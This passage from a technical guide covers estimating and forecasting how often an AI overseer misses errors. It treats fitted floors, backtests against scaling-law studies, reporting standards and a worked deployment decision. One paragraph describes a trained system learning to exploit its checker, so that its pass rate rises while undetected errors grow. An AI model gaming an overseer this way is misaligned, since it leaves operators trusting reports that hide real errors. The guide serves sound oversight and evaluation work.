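1. Before seeing the data, choose the largest floor that would be acceptable in practice. If 10% of outputs are wrong and the operator can accept permanent undetected errors in 0.5% of outputs, the margin for the miss rate is 5%.
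2. Calculate a one-sided 95% upper limit for the floor. With the profile likelihood, this is the point above the best estimate where W reaches 2.71.
3. If the limit is below the margin, report that the floor is below the margin. Otherwise, report that the data do not settle the question.

In the earlier example with 120, 70, 45, 33 and 26 undetected errors, the upper limit is about 3.2%, so the data support a claim that the floor is below 4%, but not that it is below 3%.

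A small study now tends to fail the test, so the analyst has a reason to collect enough data. If the miss rate really follows 0.40·t^(−0.3), the analyst needs about 17,000 wrong outputs at each of the six checkpoints to have an 80% chance of showing that the floor is below 5%. Adding a seventh checkpoint at t = 1,024 reduces this to roughly 600 per checkpoint.

Showing that the floor is below a given margin sometimes requires no curve fitting. As long as the miss rate does not rise again, its floor cannot be higher than any value it has already reached. If the overseer accepts 31 of 620 wrong outputs at t = 1,024, the miss rate there is 5% with an upper limit just under 7%, so the floor is below 7% whichever formula is right. This works only if the margin is above the last measured rate, which is another reason to extend the range.

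Researchers in medicine have reached a similar compromise. Strictly, a study has followed patients for long enough only if nobody can relapse after it ends. The 2024 paper on follow-up calls this unrealistic and requires only that late events have become unlikely enough. Tests of the strict requirement also have technical problems. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023) found that one established test gave false alarms well above its stated rate, especially in longer studies.

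### Mistaking a floor for slow progress

The opposite error comes from leaving the floor out of the formula. Suppose the miss rate follows the curve with the 5.5% floor, and the analyst fits a straight line to the logarithms at the six checkpoints. The best fit, 0.395·t^(−0.306), is within about half a percentage point of the true rate at every checkpoint and explains more than 99% of the variation in the logarithms. It predicts a 5% miss rate at about t = 850. An operator could do all that training or checking and never reach the target, because the true rate cannot fall below 5.5%.

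Straight-line fits of this kind are common in research on training loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted published results for six Pythia language models of different sizes trained on the same amount of data. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error by almost a factor of ten. According to the paper, a correct fit to raw loss should curve on logarithmic axes. Subtracting the floor first would straighten it, but that requires a very accurate value for the floor, which researchers usually don't have until they have fitted the curve.

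Omitting the floor can also bias comparisons between formulas. Viering and Loog discuss a study that favored a logarithmic learning curve over a power law, and point out that the study did not include a power law with a floor. A logarithmic curve eventually predicts a negative error rate, so it cannot be right in the long run.

Fitting the curve both with and without a floor helps avoid either error and shows where to measure next. At t = 256, the straight line above predicts a miss rate of 7.2%, while the curve with the 5.5% floor predicts 9.3%.

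## How well such fits have predicted later data

Without waiting for new measurements, an analyst can test how well a fitted curve forecasts. In a *backtest*, the analyst fits the curve to only the earlier part of the trajectory and compares its forecast with the later measurements.

### Running a backtest

1. Choose a cut-off and hide every later checkpoint.
2. Run the whole fitting procedure on the earlier checkpoints, including the choice of formula and fitting window.
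3. Forecast the hidden checkpoints. For each one, record the *extrapolation factor*, which is the point forecast divided by the last point used in the fit. A forecast for t = 64 from data up to t = 32 has a factor of two.
4. Score the forecasts against the measurements.
5. Move the cut-off and repeat.
6. Score some simple rivals in the same way. One is "no further change", which repeats the last measurement. Another extends a straight line through recent points, drawn against the logarithm of t.

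Comparing a fit with its rivals matters because almost any curve will forecast a nearly flat trajectory well. The table uses the previous section's example, in which an analyst fits an exponential with a floor to noise-free points on 0.40·t^(−0.3), a curve that has no floor.

| Fitted points | Forecast for | Exponential with a floor | No further change | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 17, 32 | 64 | 13.5% | 14.1% | 11.5% |
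| 4, 34, 64 | 128 | 10.9% | 11.5% | 9.3% |
| 8, 68, 128 | 256 | 8.9% | 9.3% | 7.6% |

The curves fit their points exactly, but all three forecasts are too high, and their errors are only about a quarter smaller than those from assuming no further change. If the analyst checked 1,000 wrong outputs at each new checkpoint, sampling noise could explain any one of these misses. Noise is a less plausible explanation for three misses in the same direction, although the misses are not fully independent because the windows share some points.

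A common score is the *root mean square error* (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. For counts of missed errors, the log-likelihood used in fitting also works as a score. If the overseer accepts 115 of 1,000 wrong outputs at t = 64, the log-likelihood of the true curve is 1.7 units higher than that of the exponential and 3.0 units higher than that of "no further change".

Short trajectories allow few tests. With six checkpoints, each at twice the t of the one before, an analyst who wants at least four points to fit a three-parameter curve can cut off the data only after the fourth or fifth checkpoint. This gives three forecasts, two that extrapolate t by a factor of two and one by a factor of four. If the analyst tries several formulas and keeps the one with the best backtest, its error will look too small, because the analyst used the later data to choose it. An unbiased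 error estimate then requires still later data that the analyst did not use in the choice.

### Judging a curve by its forecasts

Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, objected that researchers usually reported the parameters that best fitted their data without checking how well the curve extrapolated. Their main example was an image model's error rate on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, after the model had seen ten examples of each class. Five power laws with floors, whose exponents ranged from about 0.24 to 0.40, nearly coincided over the first 500 million training images. The curve with an exponent of 0.24 fitted those data best, but the curve with 0.40 gave the best forecasts between one and two billion images.

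The backtests covered about 90 learning curves. Each fit used the first half of a curve's range and was scored on the second half, so the extrapolation factor was never more than two. The score was the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the logarithms, which is close to a relative error when the errors are small.

Adding a floor to the power law reduced prediction errors for some measurements but not others. For the loss of five translation models, a power law without a floor had errors of 0.17 to 0.26, or roughly 20%. Adding a floor cut them to between 1.3% and 5.6%. For one- and two-example versions of five language tasks, the errors were between 0.4% and 3.2% with or without a floor. The researchers suggest that noise in those curves may explain why the floor didn't help.

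They also proposed a formula that starts near the error rate of random guessing and later becomes a power law with a floor. It gave the best forecasts on more than 70% of the image tasks. On the language tasks, it did about as well as one of the older formulas.

### Forecasting a run of 100,000 GPU-hours

The largest test here is from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues' *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, with an automatic checker judging the answers. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems kept out of training. The *pass rate* is the share of attempts that the checker accepted.

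They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate R as a function of computing effort C, measured in GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor):

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

This is the S-curve from the section on choosing a formula, turned upside down, with starting pass rate R₀, ceiling A, midpoint C_mid and steepness B.

A curve fitted to a run's data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave an estimated ceiling of 0.645. When the run was continued to 100,000 GPU-hours, it followed the forecast closely and levelled off near 0.65. Starting the fitting window at zero or 5,000 GPU-hours instead of 1,500 gave the same ceiling.

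A power law fitted to the same data did much worse.

| Fitting window (GPU-hours) | Ceiling, S-curve | Ceiling, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500–50,000 | 0.645 | 1.0 |
| 5,000–50,000 | 0.645 | 0.74 |

The power law predicted that the failure rate would fall to zero, while the S-curve predicted a floor of 35.5%. The two formulas agree once C is far above C_mid, but the power law cannot fit the bend in the early data, which shifts its estimate of the performance ceiling. That estimate was correct only when the power law was fitted to late data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

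The S-curve's success is less impressive when compared with a forecast of no further change. With the fitted values of C_mid (about 10,900) and B (1.70), the pass rate had completed 93% of its climb by 50,000 GPU-hours and would complete 98% by 100,000. Even if the pass rate had started at zero, the rise between those two points would have been only about 3 percentage points, so a forecast of no change would have been off by about that much at most. Khatri and colleagues show the match in a chart but give no numerical error, so it is unclear how much more accurate the curve was.

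A second run, with a larger model, was a harder test. The curve was fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of training and extrapolated to 45,000, a factor of 2.8. It implied a further rise of up to 6 points, and the measurements again stayed close to the curve.

To see how much the ceiling varied by chance, the researchers repeated a smaller version of the training three times. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, and they adopted 0.02 as their margin of error. Three runs give only a rough estimate of this variation.

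All these forecasts assumed that training would stay stable. A recipe modelled on the one behind DeepSeek's R1 became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, and its pass rate stopped following the fitted curve. The team's own starting recipe failed after about 3,500 GPU-hours. In the unstable runs, a growing share of answers hit the length limit and were cut off. Once that share reached 10–15%, performance usually fell and did not recover by itself. In the stable 8-billion-parameter runs, the share of cut-off answers stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training.

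The researchers built their final recipe partly from choices that had kept earlier runs stable. The recipe's success is therefore good evidence that stable runs are predictable, but it doesn't help an analyst tell from the early pass rates whether a run will stay stable. The share of cut-off answers was a better warning sign of instability than the fitted curve.

### When the better curve changes

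In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested similar forecasts on subjects outside the training data. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on 48,000 mathematics problems and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted two curves to the scores up to step 200: the S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of computing effort. Then they continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing effort.

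Both curves fitted the early scores well, with R² across the two runs and five benchmarks between 0.86 and 0.99 for the S-curve and between 0.85 and 0.98 for the line. Their forecasts could still differ widely, for the reasons given in the section on slow declines. The table applies the published coefficients to AIME 2024, a set of mathematics contest problems.

| Training problems | Curve | Fitted score at step 200 | Forecast for step 350 |
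|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | S-curve | 33.7% | 36.0% |
| Mathematics | Line | 33.8% | 38.2% |
| Mathematics and coding | S-curve | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Mathematics and coding | Line | 47.3% | 54.9% |

After step 200, the run trained only on mathematics followed the line more closely than the S-curve. The run that included coding levelled off, and the S-curve was closer on the mathematics benchmarks, a planning benchmark and the average score. Choosing a curve based on the first run would therefore have meant using the wrong one for the second. On AIME 2024, the S-curve's forecast for the second run rose by less than a point after step 200, so a forecast of no change would have been almost as good.

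Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning. The average over benchmarks was steadier than the individual scores. Like Khatri's team, Cheng and colleagues chart the later results but do not give forecast errors.

Their fitted ceilings could also change a lot with the unit used to measure effort, even when the scores were the same. For the second run's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the S-curve had a ceiling of 48.5% with effort measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with effort measured in training steps. The score at step 200 was already 36.7%, so the first fit left room for another 11.8 percentage points of improvement and the second for only 1.3. The paper warns against reading these ceilings as long-run limits. It also proves that, in a simplified model of training, both the S-curve and the line are good approximations over a limited range,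 and says that longer forecasts need separate testing.

### A numerical comparison with simple rivals

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research group, gives numerical forecast errors. Five AI agents worked for 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, such as improving software or proving theorems, and received feedback as they went. The researchers tracked each agent's best score so far, averaged over the tasks, then fitted an S-curve to the first 6.5 hours and forecast the rest, an extrapolation factor of about 1.8. The forecast RMSE was below 1.0 point on a 100-point scale for every agent.

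The published scores make it possible to test two simpler forecasts. The first repeats the score at 6 hours. The second extends a straight line through the scores at 2 and 6 hours, with time on a logarithmic axis. The table gives each forecast's RMSE over the scores at 8, 10 and 12 hours.

| Agent | Score at 6 hours | Score at 12 hours | RMSE, no further change | RMSE, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
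| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.0 | 31.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The S-curve clearly beat a forecast of no further change, but a line through two points did about as well as the S-curve for most agents. The S-curve's advantage was clearest for Opus 4.8, whose progress slowed the most. A backtest over such a short range therefore gives only modest support for the S-curve's ceiling. The researchers describe the ceiling as the score attainable over the fitted range, which may be lower than the true limit.

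Two features of the measure made forecasting easier. It averaged over 134 tasks, which smoothed out the stalls and jumps common on individual tasks. It also tracked the best score so far, which cannot fall, whereas the share of errors that an overseer misses can rise or fall.

### Longer forecasts and irregular curves

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) collected training losses from 485 language models and used them to estimate more than 1,000 scaling laws. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to part of the data from a family of models and predicted the loss of the family's largest model. They found that about a third of a training run is usually enough to estimate its final loss, provided the fit leaves out roughly the first tenth of the run. This is an extrapolation factor of about three.

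The fits typically reached a relative error of about 4% at best. Random variation limits how much better a forecast could be, since retraining the same model with a different seed can change its loss by up to 3.5%.

A 4% error in predicting a language model's loss can be large relative to the reducible part, because most of the loss may be irreducible. Suppose the final loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.82, as in the refit of the Chinchilla data. An error of 4% is 0.08, or 44% of the part above the floor. A forecast can therefore be accurate enough for comparing two models and still provide little information about the floor.

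Forecasts over a larger range were sometimes much worse. In one test, Choshen and colleagues took the terms for model size from an earlier study and fitted only the remaining parameters to each family. For Meta's OPT models, the error in predicting the 175-billion-parameter model was 15% when the largest model in the fit had 30 billion parameters, 25% when it had 13 billion and 37% when it had 8.7 billion. But for the OLMo family, they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model from 1-billion-parameter ones with an error below 1%, so the extrapolation factor alone doesn't determine how reliable a forecast will be.

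All these forecasts assume that the trajectory follows some simple curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* tested this assumption on 46 language tasks from an earlier study. A larger model's training loss is easier to forecast than its task scores, so knowing how scores depend on loss would let researchers predict the scores too. On 18 of the tasks (39%), the scores closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. The other 28 were either irregular in the ways described in the section on breaks or too noisy.

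The 39% figure is the share of tasks with a close fit, and the paper did not test forecasts on held-out data. The rate of successful forecasts could be lower, since a close fit may still extrapolate badly, or higher with a more flexible formula. The paper also found that the pattern for a given task could change between studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, changed direction in one study and followed a clean trend in another, although both used some of the same training data. A successful backtest in one setting is therefore weak evidence about another.

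The table puts the results side by side.

| Study | Measure | Curve | Extrapolation factor | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Loss of translation models | Power law with a floor | 2 | 1.3–5.6% |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Scores on language tasks | Power law with a floor | Up to 2 | 0.4–3.2% |
| Khatri and colleagues | Pass rate in mathematics | S-curve | 2 and 2.8 | Close match in charts; no figure |
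| Cheng and colleagues | Benchmark scores | S-curve and line | Nearly 2 | Charts only; the better curve varied |
| *EdgeBench* | Best score so far, averaged over 134 tasks | S-curve | 1.8 | Below 1.0 point |
| Choshen and colleagues | Final loss from part of a run | Chinchilla formula | About 3 | About 4% is typically the best across all their fits |
| Choshen and colleagues | Loss of a larger OLMo model | Chinchilla formula, borrowed size terms | 7 (model size) | Below 1% |
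| Choshen and colleagues | Loss of the largest OPT model | Chinchilla formula, borrowed size terms | 6, 13 and 20 (model size) | 15%, 25% and 37% |
| *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* | Task scores against training loss | Line after a transformation | No forecast | 18 of 46 tasks fitted closely |

None of these forecasts went beyond about three times the fitted range of training or time. They therefore support a forecast for twice as much training better than they support a claim about a floor.

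### What may not carry over to undetected errors

These studies measured loss, task scores or pass rates, not how many errors an overseer missed. The lookup experiment described at the start was in effect a small, failed backtest on a miss rate. The fitted curve levelled off at about 50%, but the true miss rate reached zero. Although the extrapolation factor was only three, the curve did hardly better than a forecast of no further change.

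The biggest difference is that the system may change which errors it makes. Suppose an overseer misses 10% of obvious errors and 80% of subtle ones. An analyst forecasts 10 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones per 1,000 outputs, so 17 should get past the overseer. If the system instead makes 30 subtle errors and no obvious ones, 24 get past. The forecast of the raw error rate is right, but 41% more errors go undetected than predicted.

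A pass rate can hide such a change completely, because it counts wrong answers that the checker accepts. If the system learns to produce more of these, its pass rate may rise along a smooth curve while its undetected-error rate also rises. An early backtest won't reveal this if the system has not yet learned to exploit the checker, just as the early pass rates in Khatri's study did not indicate the coming instability.

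The reasons for expecting a particular curve may not apply either. *EdgeBench* derives its S-curve by assuming that each solved part of a task helps the agent solve others. If x is the share solved, the rate of progress is proportional to x(1 − x), which peaks when half the task is solved. But an overseer that rereads the same outputs may learn nothing from the errors it has already caught. Its miss rate could still follow an S-curve for another reason, such as each error having its own threshold for being caught, but the success of the agents' curve is not evidence for that.

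Undetected errors are also harder to measure precisely. Each pass rate in Khatri's study came from 16,000 automatically checked attempts, whereas an audit may cover only a few hundred outputs. When the true miss rate is 10%, estimating it with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points (4% of the rate) takes about 5,600 wrong outputs. With a smaller sample, a backtest may not distinguish a good forecast from one that assumes no further change. Reference labels that miss the subtler errors can also make a forecast look better than it is.

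Analysts can adapt the backtest to some of these problems. If they have labels for the kind of error, they can forecast obvious and subtle errors separately, then check both forecasts and the mix of the two kinds. A drift in the mix is a warning even when the forecast of the total is accurate, much as the share of cut-off answers was a warning in Khatri's runs. With several training runs, they can choose the formula on some and score it on the others to test whether the choice carries over to a new run. If they will train the deployed system against the overseer, they should also include at least one run trained that way.

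## Reporting a fitted floor and deciding on it

Before fitting a floor, an analyst chooses the labels, the checkpoints, the fitting window and the formula. Any of these choices could have produced the result, and a reader who sees only the fitted value and its interval cannot tell whether one of them did.

Reports often leave these choices out. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on how AI models' performance changes with scale, most of them about language models. Of these, 45 fitted a power law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 shared their analysis code, and 17 shared their measurements or trained models.

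The researchers also refitted published data, changing one choice at a time. The table shows the results for the 245 training runs recovered from the Chinchilla chart. Each row gives the fits' smallest and largest estimates of the best model size for the computing budget of Llama 3 405B.

| Choice that varied | Smallest recommended model (parameters) | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Separate or equal exponents in the formula | 500 billion | 1 trillion |
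| Starting points for the search | 300 billion | 1 trillion |
| Measure of error to minimise | 1 trillion | 3 trillion |
| Which runs to include | 200 billion | 3 trillion |

Changing the optimiser gave even stranger results, including a recommendation of about 2 × 10²³ parameters trained on 30 tokens. That mistake is obvious, but a reader could easily accept any of the recommendations in the table. A search started from Hoffmann and colleagues' published coefficients returned nearly the same law as theirs, although a search from the full grid found a better fit. A reader who didn't know the starting point might mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

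These results are about the best model size, not a floor on undetected errors, but the formula has the same parts. Li and colleagues found no clear pattern in how the choices affected the results, so a reader cannot correct for a choice that the analyst does not report.

### What to report

| Item | What the reader needs |
|---|---|
| Decision | The choice that depends on the forecast, the tolerated error rate and the planned budget |
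| Counts | At every point, the number of outputs, wrong outputs, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct outputs |
| Reference labels | Who or what made them, their sensitivity and specificity, and the sample sizes behind those two figures |
| What stayed fixed | The overseer's version, prompt and settings, the test items, and the date of any change |
| Fitting window | Which points the analyst left out, why, and whether they decided this before seeing the fit |
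| Curves | Every formula tried, with its floor, log-likelihood and forecast |
| Search | What it minimised, where it started and the code |
| Uncertainty | What the analyst resampled, how often, and which sources of variation the interval omits |
| Backtest | The error and extrapolation factor of each forecast, next to the error of "no further change" |

The counts matter most because a reader can use them to fit a different curve, switch between the undetected-error rate and the miss rate, or correct for label errors differently.

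Naming the decision is useful because outsiders often cannot work it out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a document arguing that a Google DeepMind model was safe. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the document in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research.

The fitting window needs its own entry because the usual intervals are calculated with the window fixed. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that the best-fit parameters were sensitive to the window even for the Chinchilla data, and that this variation is separate from the bootstrap intervals. Changing the window can even reverse a trend. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks the cost of having an AI model complete a task, the fitted price trend was upward with a 7-month window and downward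 with the 13-month window the researchers had chosen in advance. Both trends' intervals included zero, and the researchers concluded that the data "cannot distinguish a rise from a fall".

The report should also include failed fits. Ding flagged fits whose exponent hit its upper limit or whose amplitude collapsed to zero, but kept them in the reported distribution of results. Dropping them would have made the method look more reliable than it was.

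One sentence is usually enough to explain an interval. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) resampled whole experimental runs 1,500 times and refitted the law each time. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) resampled only the held-out results and kept the fitted laws fixed, and it states that its intervals exclude uncertainty from training seeds and fitting. Both would appear in a table as "95% interval", though they cover different sources of uncertainty.

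Backtest scores should appear next to the score on the fitted data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports both for each law. One of its fits has an R² of 0.986 on the fitted data and between 0.937 and 0.961 on three held-out sets.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

How strongly to word a conclusion depends on how likely the same result would have been if the conclusion were false. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to tests for harmful outputs. If 520 prompts produce no harmful outputs, the odds that the harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by only 23%.

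The same calculation works for floors. In the earlier comparison of two curves, a test with six checkpoints found no floor 82% of the time when the floor was 5.5% and 95% of the time when there was none. Finding no floor multiplies the odds of a 5.5% floor, relative to no floor, by 0.82/0.95, or 0.86, which barely changes them. With the checkpoint at t = 1,024 added, the test misses the 5.5% floor only 7% of the time, so the same finding divides the odds by about 14.

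A floor also needs support from more than one formula. An analyst can call a curve adequate if its residuals show no pattern, its likelihood is close to the best, and it beats a forecast of "no further change" in a backtest, with the cut-offs set in advance. The following wordings cover four common results. The figures in the second come from the example with 120, 70, 45, 33 and 26 undetected errors per 1,000 outputs, and those in the other three are invented.

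When every adequate curve has a floor:

> The miss rate fell from 40% to 8% between 1,000 and 1,024,000 training steps. All three curves that fit adequately level off above zero, and the 95% intervals for their floors together run from 4% to 7%. Curves without a floor fit clearly worse. If the same process continues, the overseer will probably still miss at least 4% of errors after more training of this kind.

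When only one family of curves needs a floor:

> The undetected-error rate fell from 12% to 2.6% over 16,000 training steps. An exponential curve levels off at 2.9%, but a power law fits about as well with a floor of 2% or with none. The data do not show whether there is a floor. At 32,000 steps, the best-fitting curves predict an error rate between 1.4% and 2.9%.

When the rate is falling and no adequate curve needs a floor:

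> The miss rate fell from 38% with one reading to 12% with 32, and was still falling. Every curve that fits adequately is compatible with no floor and with a floor as high as 8%. A study of this size would fail to detect a 5% floor more often than not. With 64 readings, the expected miss rate is between 8% and 11%.

If the upper limit for the floor is below an equivalence margin set in advance, the analyst can add that the floor is below that margin, but not that it is zero.

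When the gap is growing:

The undetected-error rate rose from 1.5% to 2.6% between 4,000 and 32,000 training steps. The raw error rate stayed near 10%, so the miss rate rose from about 15% to 26%. The data do not show where the rise will end. If it continues at the recent pace, the undetected-error rate at 64,000 steps will be between 2.5% and 3.5%.

### Why a forecast range is usually more useful than a floor

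Curves with different floors may still give similar predictions at the budget an operator plans to use, as in the example with 120 to 26 errors.

| Curve | At 32,000 steps | At 160,000 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law without a floor | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Power law with a floor | 2.3% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Exponential with a floor | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The curves differ by 1.5 percentage points at 32,000 steps and by 2.9 in the limit. An operator who can tolerate 4% doesn't need to know which curve is right. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* explains why the gap widens. An error in the exponent matters more the farther the curve is extrapolated from the data on a log scale, and estimating the floor adds uncertainty.

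The analyst builds a forecast range by calculating an interval at the planned budget for each adequate curve and reporting the lowest and highest ends. Mlodozeniec and Frei likewise argue that forecasts of validation loss (a model's loss on data kept out of training) should account for every nearly optimal fit, because the one the software returns depends on incidental settings. If backtests at a similar extrapolation factor missed by more than the forecast range implies, the analyst should widen it. The forecasting record in the previous section gives little support for extrapolating beyond about three times the fitted range.

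The planned budget is also the right place to test the fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) judges a scaling law by whether it predicts held-out runs at the scale where people will make decisions, not by how elegant the formula is.

### A worked decision

Suppose a company tolerates undetected errors in at most 3% of outputs and plans to have an overseer model read each output 64 times. It has measurements for up to eight readings, and the curves that fit these measurements adequately predict an undetected-error rate between 2% and 6% at 64 readings. The low end comes from curves that keep falling, and the high end from curves with a floor.

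The company can deploy the system, extend the measurements to 64 readings before choosing, or change the overseer. The table lists invented costs in thousands of dollars, on the assumption that the extra measurements give the right answer and that a new overseer would meet the tolerance.

| Option | Cost if the true rate is at most 3% | Cost if it is above 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0 | 600 |
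| Extend the measurements, then choose | 50 | 250 |
| Change the overseer now | 200 | 200 |

If p is the probability that the rate is above 3%, the expected costs are 600p for deploying, 50 + 200p for measuring and 200 for changing the overseer. Measuring is cheapest when p is between 12.5% and 75%. The forecast range doesn't give an exact value for p, but 3% is well inside that range, so a p between 12.5% and 75% is plausible. A company that had to choose without measuring should deploy only if p is below one third.

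The extra measurement is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) makes this point about alarms that prompt an AI agent to restart a failing task. Even a perfect alarm produces no extra successes if the restarted task always fails too. Similarly, the $50,000 is wasted if the company would replace the overseer whatever the result.

The company should measure directly at 64 readings, because adding points below eight readings would leave most of the extrapolation in place. Suppose it runs 64 readings on each of 2,000 new outputs, and experts check the ones the overseer accepts. If they find 47 undetected errors or fewer, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the undetected error rate is below 3%, and the company can deploy. If they find 74 or more, the lower limit is above 3%, and it should change the overseer. A count from 48 to 73 would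 not establish whether the rate is above or below 3%. With this audit, the company would clear a system with a true rate of 2% about 88% of the time and reject one with a true rate of 4% about 77% of the time.

The company must choose the sample size in advance. If it adds outputs in batches and stops at the first good result, the ordinary limits are too optimistic. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a stopping rule for a related quantity, the chance of a failure not yet seen in testing. Testing ends when an upper bound on that chance, designed for repeated checking, falls below a preset threshold.

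If the horizontal axis were training steps, the company might be unable to jump to the planned point. More labels at existing checkpoints would still help, especially at the ends of the range. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that when the floor is known, a forecast from a straight line fitted to the logarithms is a weighted sum of the measurements. With measurements at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 thousand steps and a forecast for 32 thousand, the weights are −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A 10% error in the part above the floor therefore moves the forecast for that part by about 8% if the error is at the last checkpoint, and by 2% if it is at the middle one.

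### The costs of the two mistakes

If the company mistakes slow progress for a floor, it replaces an overseer that would have met the tolerance. In the example this wastes $200,000, and the company must start a new trajectory because the old measurements do not describe the new overseer.

If the company mistakes a floor for slow progress and deploys, the mistake costs it $600,000. It might instead buy more readings, but if the floor is 5%, even a thousand per output will not bring the rate of undetected errors down to 3%, and each extra reading may cause more correct outputs to be rejected. Mistaking a floor for slow progress is also harder to discover, because the overseer's log does not show which accepted outputs contain errors. Unless someone audits those outputs or a user complains, the company may go on paying for it.

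Financial auditors face two similar risks when they test a company's controls on a sample, trusting a control too much and trusting it too little. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), covers both and treats the second as a matter of efficiency. Under a paragraph of an older PCAOB standard, *AU350 38*, auditors chose a sample size by considering the error rate they could tolerate, the rate they expected and the acceptable risk of trusting the control too much. The audit of 2,000 outputs uses the same three quantities, at 3%, 2% and 5% respectively.

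Trusting the overseer too little can sometimes be the worse mistake. If exceeding the tolerance cost only $100,000, deploying at once would be the cheapest option, no matter how likely that was to happen. A new overseer may also be slower or have worse blind spots, and delaying a useful system can harm the people who would have used it. But if the 3% limit is a legal requirement, the company cannot trade it against other costs and cannot deploy until an audit supports doing so.

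Whatever the company decides, it should record how close the result was to the limit. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example with a limit of 1% for unsafe robot actions. At release, testers counted 4 unsafe actions in 1,500 episodes, which put the upper bound on the true rate at 0.61%. A later check found 10 in 2,000, which raised the upper bound to 0.85%. The system passed both times, but its margin shrank from 0.39 to 0.15 percentage points, which would not be visible in a record of only the two passes.
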